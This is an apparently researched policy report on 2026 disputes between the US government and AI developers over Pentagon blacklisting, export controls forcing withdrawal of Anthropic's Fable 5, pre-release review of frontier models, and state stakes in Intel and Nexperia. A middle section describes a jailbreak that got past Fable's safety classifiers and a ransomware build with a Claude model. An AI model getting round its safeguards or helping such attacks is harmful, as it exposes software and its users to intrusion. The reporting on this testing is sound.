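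Henderson argued that a word in a list should take its meaning from the words around it. She read "manipulate," which appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that could enforce such restrictions would be certain to manipulate its product, and so would always count as a risk.

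The text partly supports both readings. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law had "adversary," and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, so the majority could reasonably conclude that the new law was broader. But almost every software company designs its product so that customers can't do certain things with it. A definition that covers all of them doesn't separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, which leaves the finding of necessity as the only real limit. That limit may not be very strong, because the majority gave the Pentagon considerable deference on the finding.

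The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had skipped the notice by claiming urgency, but it sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, considered the reply, and refused on June 3 to reverse its decision. Katsas held that any error was therefore harmless, and that the need to act quickly justified the Pentagon in hearing the company's side after it had acted.

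### Did the government punish speech?

The two courts disagree about the First Amendment. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found no causal connection. Katsas's reasoning, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. After Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, officials kept negotiating and acted only when he refused the term.

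Lin noted from the same history that the two exclusions were also old. The Pentagon had accepted them for two years while praising Claude and granting Anthropic clearances. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing the contract term or for its public statements, because the new demand and the public quarrel arrived within a few weeks of each other. The February 24 meeting supports the majority's view, since Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the term and didn't ask Amodei to stop talking to newspapers. Michael's memorandum is direct evidence for Lin's view, because it named the company's conduct in the press as something that increased the risk. The breadth of the original punishment also supports her. Refusing a contract term could explain why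 the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth told a contractor to stop using it for payroll. The D.C. Circuit didn't have to account for that part of his announcement because it was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Henderson did not address the First Amendment question because she thought the statute decided the case.

The two decisions' readings of the statutes are compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, but that her ruling did not control a case under the 2018 law. Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon work despite its win in California.

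### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also repeated its complaints about retaliation and the lack of advance notice. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

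By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, but three cases are a small sample, and full rehearings are rare. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

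### Replacing Claude

When the Navy disliked Marconi's terms for radio sets, it bought German sets instead. The Pentagon also turned to competitors in 2026, but it penalized Anthropic, the supplier it was leaving.

It is hard to say exactly when the military stopped using Claude. Hegseth's announcement allowed six months, until about August 27, and the chief information officer's 180-day deadline fell on September 1 or 2. But in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that only about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The department therefore missed its own deadline, and it is unclear whether it met the later one.

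Several civilian departments stopped using Claude within days of Trump's post in February, though Lin's injunction suspended Trump's ban a month later. In April Anthropic offered the government Mythos, a newer model, for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on April 17. Around the same time, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing Claude. Lin noted that the government never explained why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

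OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. By its own account, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and still obtained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which it tied to existing law and Pentagon policy. In a memo to his staff that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater" and accused both OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the arrangement. He was not neutral, but he had identified a real difference. Limits tied to existing law and policy stop binding the government when the law or policy changes, whereas Anthropic wanted its two exclusions to hold regardless.

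The January directive already required "any lawful use" language from every AI supplier. In June, according to Constantin, a presidential memorandum also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. That addresses the Pentagon's fear of losing a tool in the middle of an operation more directly than blacklisting does. It also leaves a company less free to change its mind after it signs. Henderson thought the designation would affect other suppliers too, because whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

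## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models and government review before release

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into software. Mythos could find vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder misuse a program) even in open-source code that experts had been checking for decades, and it could combine several of them into a complete attack without human guidance. A company that runs such a model on its own software can repair the flaws before criminals find them, so it mattered a great deal who got access first.

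Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the public. Through a program called Glasswing, it gave access to 12 American technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more US software companies, in consultation with security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to The Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government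 asked. The Post reported that the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that by early June the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's first response was a voluntary program under Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2. Companies can give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before they release it. In May he had declined to sign a draft that set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

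The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until August 1 to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies also had to design a framework that works roughly as follows:

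1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although many news reports described a 30-day review before public release. It also points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The order doesn't define a trusted partner either. A willing developer and the government could keep a model from the public indefinitely.

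The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer limits only what agencies can do under that section. Another section preserves all the powers agencies already have by law and bars anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export law, and a company could not sue based on the disclaimer.

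Under Trump's order even reporting was voluntary, though President Biden's 2023 order had required it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

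Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models.

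At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing an export license requirement on both models. Normally, a company checks the department's public regulations to see whether it needs a license to send a product to a particular country. If it does, it applies to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a license. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

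Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use the models. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a company shows controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco, for example, the law treats that as an export to France, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. The letter applied the same idea to using the models, including use by Anthropic's own foreign employees.

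Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and breaking the order could bring civil and criminal penalties. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available. An export license requirement normally lets a company keep selling at home, as makers of encryption software did in the 1990s. Because this order depended on users' nationality, Anthropic lost its domestic market for the two models too.

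Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and used export law to stop the release for everyone. An official's comment to Axios, quoted in the article, supports that reading. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

### Two accounts of the danger

The two sides disagree about how the order came about. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had never told it of a national security threat. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort." Both accounts could be accurate if the 90 minutes came after hours of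 calls.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who set out the government's case in public, wrote that Anthropic had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. He said the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon," and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness." Sacks also denied that the order was connected to the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic. But Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His post made the denial less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the dispute influenced Lutnick.

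In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company argued that if officials applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak.

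Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. According to the company, Amazon's technique got Fable to answer requests within that margin but did not give access to the dangerous abilities the classifiers protected. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

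These tests are the most specific evidence either side has published, although Anthropic was assessing its own model. If the results are correct, Amazon's report did not show that Fable gave an attacker anything new. The tests are weaker evidence of what the technique might have done elsewhere, because a method that exposes minor flaws in one program might expose serious ones in another. Trying it on well-defended software would show whether it does. Anthropic said the technique revealed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this.

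An official also gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That concern would apply to any company's model with similar abilities. Yet *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government reportedly had no plans at the time to put export controls on comparable models.

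### What Anthropic agreed to

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the order. Until then the order had kept some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model, and Rozenshtein had warned that such a rule might exclude the people needed to repair the model.

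Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier would also make Fable refuse more harmless coding requests and pass them to an older model. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why Commerce had to act within hours.

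Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

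Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. It promised to give officials early access to any new model that significantly advances capabilities that matter to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, set up teams for joint research, and provide computing power for government testing. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government. But the executive order had presented early access as voluntary, and Anthropic was now promising it to a department that could shut off its models again.

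### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI was soon affected too. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

OpenAI complied the next day. About 20 companies got access, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and thought it might have to release it in stages, but had not expected them to vet each customer. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer." He wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open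 launch.

OpenAI described the restriction as voluntary but said such a process should not become "the long-term default." It argued that the limits kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. The company accepted the limits because it thought cooperation was the best route to a broad release. OpenAI judged the strongest version of GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

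The administration cleared the model for general release after CAISI tested it, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on July 7. OpenAI set the public launch for July 9, thirteen days after the limited one. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee treated the request to OpenAI as a sign that Anthropic had not been a special case and as the start of a policy for the whole industry.

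### A framework that stayed secret

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Companies reviewed it at a meeting in Washington the next day, where officials said they would not publish it. According to The Next Web, the test and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not, and the administration chose to withhold it.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art." It left out open models, which anyone can download and run. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the framework's purpose, because a review before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones. Commerce could make Anthropic turn off a model on the company's own servers, but nobody can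 recall an open model after thousands of people have copied it, just as prosecutors could not recall Philip Zimmermann's encryption program.

The secrecy also made it harder for companies to volunteer. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies outside the meeting would not opt in because they knew too little about the process. Smaller labs complained to Fortune that they could not see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The list may matter more to a small company than the review, because a competitor on it could use the best models weeks earlier.

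On September 29 the White House unveiled what headlines called a "super intelligence" executive order, together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the June framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

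### Is this licensing?

A license is permission required before acting, with a penalty for acting without it. No public rule requires American developers to get permission before releasing a model. Whether they need it in practice depends on what would happen to a company that refused to take part in government review.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
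| Government action | Export license requirement three days after release | Request to limit the release beforehand | Offer to review covered models before release |
| Legal force | Binding, with civil and criminal penalties | None claimed | Voluntary |
| Early users | Nobody until June 26, then approved partners for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies | Partners that the developer and government choose together |
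| Time without general access | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 | Not public |
| Standard for approval | None published | None published | Classified threshold |

The best evidence that refusal would have consequences comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials had used one of those tools on Anthropic a month earlier. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June 12 order is an implicit threat behind every later request, and Kessler's answer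 came close to making that threat explicit.

The review process may not amount to a licensing system. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay even without Anthropic's example, since it had been consulting officials for weeks and wanted their goodwill. The government has not publicly refused any model for good, and it cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. The leaked exclusion of open models would also let a developer avoid review by releasing its model openly.

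A license holder can usually rely on its permission, but AI companies have no such assurance. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the Commerce Department forced the model off the market three days after launch. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the two companies in June and July. The term is harder to defend for the months since August, because the public does not know which models companies submitted or whether officials delayed any of them.

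### Legal objections

The framework needs no statute as long as it is truly voluntary, but the June 12 order needed one. Lutnick cited two sources of authority. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A Commerce regulation requires a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that risk in what was publicly known about the models, but the firm's lawyers know of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in the world.

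The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person who sends Claude a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

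Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival trains another model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign labs of doing this. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this answer probably fails because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggested instead that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology when they help someone build a cyber weapon. That theory might justify blocking particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

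Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. After it was published, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." Bullock seems closer to right, because Commerce has a good case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling every conversation with the model.

No court has ruled on the controls. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 because it had lost access to Fable, and dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, though a company can still argue that an order went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Companies also have a practical reason not to sue a department whose approval they may want for their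 next model. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March, but in June it sent engineers to negotiate.

The lack of published criteria is a separate problem, because a developer cannot design a model to stay below a threshold it has not seen, or show that officials treated a rival more leniently. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party's committee early access before an election and denies it to the other's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

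Members of both parties raised related complaints at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily bring more security. He also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and said none was required to.

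### The case for acting quickly

The argument for the June 12 order is that a jailbreak can spread around the world in hours, while writing a regulation takes months. If officials believed that anyone could use Fable to attack a bank or a power grid, waiting for proof would have been irresponsible. A mistaken temporary order would cost Anthropic some revenue and inconvenience its customers. Failing to act on a real threat could be much worse, and withdrawing the model later would not undo the harm. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

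Some of the administration's critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress says the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might legitimately have done something similar. Only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protection against arbitrary or political decisions.

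The order also hurt security, because American companies lost a tool for finding their own weaknesses while foreign criminals kept whatever other models they had. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used an ordinary Claude model to build working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. He thought the government should concentrate on securing computer systems.

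Urgency is a decent justification for an emergency pause, even one whose legal basis is uncertain. It does not explain why Lutnick's letter omitted the specific concern, which officials could have described privately to a company that already had the Amazon report. Urgency is an even weaker explanation for not publishing the unclassified parts of the framework, since the agencies had 60 days to write it and, by November, had had three more months to publish those parts. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to deadlines, how officials choose partners, or what a company can do when it disagrees with a decision.

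Evidence that could settle much of the dispute over June 12 probably already exists. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI does such assessments. A written CAISI assessment from before 5:21 p.m. that day would support him. So would a test showing that Amazon's technique let Fable break into well-defended systems when GPT-5.5 could not. If the same test showed no difference between the two models, Anthropic would be right that officials had recalled its product over a capability its competitors already sold.

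Answering the licensing question requires other records, starting with the framework. If a developer may release a covered model after 30 days whatever officials think, the government is running a review with a waiting period. Messages between officials and companies would show whether anyone mentioned export controls when asking for a delay. The clearest test would come if a developer released a covered model over the government's objection, because Commerce would then have to decide whether to send another letter.

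## Government shares and control orders: Intel, Nexperia and the AI companies

The Commerce Department was already a large shareholder in Intel, the American chipmaker, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. It had agreed to take about a tenth of Intel in August 2025. Less than six weeks after that agreement, the Dutch government gave itself the power to overrule the managers of another chipmaker, Nexperia, without buying any shares. By the summer of 2026, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both proposing that the public own part of the leading AI companies.

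### What a shareholding gives a government

A share is a claim on a company's profits, usually with a vote at shareholder meetings. An owner with most of the votes can choose the directors, who choose the managers. An owner with 5 or 10 percent can rarely decide anything alone. The terms of a deal can remove some of these rights or add others, such as a board seat, access to internal information, or a veto over particular decisions like closing a factory. A shareholder has control if it can make the company do things its managers would not have chosen. The holder of a passive stake waits for the money and leaves the decisions to others.

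A government can have control over a company without a financial stake in it. In June 2025 the Trump administration took a "golden share," a special share that carries vetoes, in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist* describes this as control over business decisions with no direct financial stake. The administration has since used the share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

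The US government took a 60.8 percent majority stake in General Motors in a $50 billion rescue after the 2008 financial crisis, then sold the shares over several years and lost $10.5 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*.

### How grants became Intel shares

Intel had won large grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States, but the government had not yet paid most of the money. In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met him at the White House on August 11. On August 22 Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in return for the grants.

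Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, describes the exchange. Part of the money came from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining CHIPS Act grant | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

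The government bought its Intel shares for less than the market price. Intel put the Secure Enclave shares into escrow, where a third party holds them and releases them as the government makes each payment. If the government never makes some of the payments, for any reason, it still gets half of the remaining shares for free.

The government's stake in Intel is mostly passive. Intel announced that the government would hold 9.9 percent of the company, with no board seat or special right to information. The department must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would break the agreement, interfere with Intel's obligations under it, or seriously harm the company's relationship with the US government. These terms protect the board from other shareholders, because a large block of votes will nearly always support it.

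One term does give Intel a good reason to keep its factories. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The right lasts five years. At Intel's closing price of $56.28 on November 6, 2026, using this right would have gained the government about $8.7 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

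Intel could legally have refused the deal, but court documents show how hard the government pushed. Drawing on reporting by WIRED, Stan (2026) writes in *'Rejection will have consequences'* that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could say no, but added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive in their current form. The directors approved the deal two days later.

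Richard Paisner, a shareholder, is suing the board and the department, alleging that the directors "caved to the government's extortion." Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10. Intel wrote the notes of Shapiro's call itself, but it wrote them before the lawsuit, so they are fairly good evidence of pressure. They don't show that the deal was bad for Intel, which got its money sooner and with fewer conditions.

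### Has the Intel stake paid off?

The government's Intel stake has made a large profit on paper. According to Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, the shares were worth about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, when Intel closed at a record $140.94, and about $24 billion on November 6. The November value was still 2.75 times the price in the agreement. On July 2 Trump said the government had made "60 or $70 billion," but even at the June record the paper gain was about $52 billion.

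The government could not have sold at that price anyway. The agreement barred it from selling for a year after the deal closed, which happened in late August 2025 at the earliest. Since that year ended, it has been able to sell only through large public offerings. The government's percentage of Intel has also shrunk. Intel had about 5.02 billion shares in March (Intel, 2026), and its *Form 8-K* (2026) reports the sale of another 242 million in August at $95 each, so the government's 433.3 million shares now come to roughly 8 percent.

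When the deal was announced, Trump wrote that the United States had paid nothing for the shares. That is true in the sense that Intel had already won the grants, but in return for the shares the government gave up conditions attached to those grants, and with them some of its power to insist that Intel build factories. The agreement released Intel from most of its obligations under the main grant. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that it also removed profit-sharing terms from an earlier $2.2 billion payment, along with clawback terms, which let the government recover its money if a company doesn't do what it promised.

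Lincicome (2026) argues in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that Intel's share price does not vindicate the deal. The price is weak evidence for or against the deal, because Arm and Marvell, two other chip companies, also reached records in June and then fell by more than half. Investors' changing hopes for AI chips probably explain most of the rise and fall.

The Intel deal was followed by many others. Lincicome wrote in August that the Cato Institute's running tally had reached 31 federal equity deals, in steel, critical minerals, semiconductors, nuclear power, rocket motors and quantum computing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* lists 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, 17 of them by the Commerce Department. The two lists probably use different definitions of a stake.

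The legal basis for these deals is uncertain, and Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might find its agreement unauthorized. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* predicts lawsuits if the government regularly demands shares in return for contracts or permits, but says more selective deals may escape challenge.

### Nexperia: control without shares

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics companies need in large numbers. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, but the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for about $4.5 billion. Factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips, test them and package them.

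On September 30, 2025, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used. The order let him block or reverse any company decision that might harm Nexperia, its future in Europe or the supply of its chips, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It did not interfere with normal production. It could last at most a year, according to the ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Karremans kept the order confidential until other parties revealed it on October 12.

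He said he had acted because Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. In a second letter, on November 19, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs added that there had been plans to close or greatly shrink the European sites afterwards.

The order also came a day after the United States extended its sanctions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, as Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025) noted. Dutch News' *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025) reports that Karremans told parliament there had been "absolutely no pressure from the Americans." But the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says officials had been trying to get Nexperia exempted from the American rule. The rule may have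 added to the urgency even if nobody in Washington asked for the order.

Wingtech lost control of Nexperia mainly through a court case. On October 1 several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to investigate how the company was being run. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an independent administrator. Karremans insisted that his own order was not a takeover and had only made him a supervisor, which is a fair description, since he could stop decisions but not run the company. The order and the court case were legally separate, though the Dutch state joined the case to explain its concerns.

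| | Intel shares | U.S. Steel golden share | Nexperia order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial claim | About 10 percent of the company at first | None | None |
| Power over decisions | Little, apart from the penalty for giving up the foundry | Veto over some decisions | Power to block or reverse harmful decisions |
| Agreement of the company | Yes, under pressure | Yes, as part of a takeover | None needed |

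The order was meant to protect Europe's chip supply, but it helped set off a shortage within weeks. China responded on October 4 by requiring Nexperia's Chinese sites to get export licenses, the same kind of measure the US government later used on Anthropic. Uncertainty and delays over the licenses left customers short of chips, and some had to stop production.

On November 1 the United States and China announced an arrangement to restart the exports. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after China began approving shipments. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court's measures also stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of the company.

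A year later, Wingtech and Nexperia are still fighting. In July, NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister had tried to settle the dispute on a visit to Beijing. Wingtech had sued in a Chinese court in May for about $1.2 billion and the return of its control of Nexperia, and the court froze some of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and its former Chinese arm, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

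On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw claims from the Chinese court, with penalties of up to €300 million. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of the year. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

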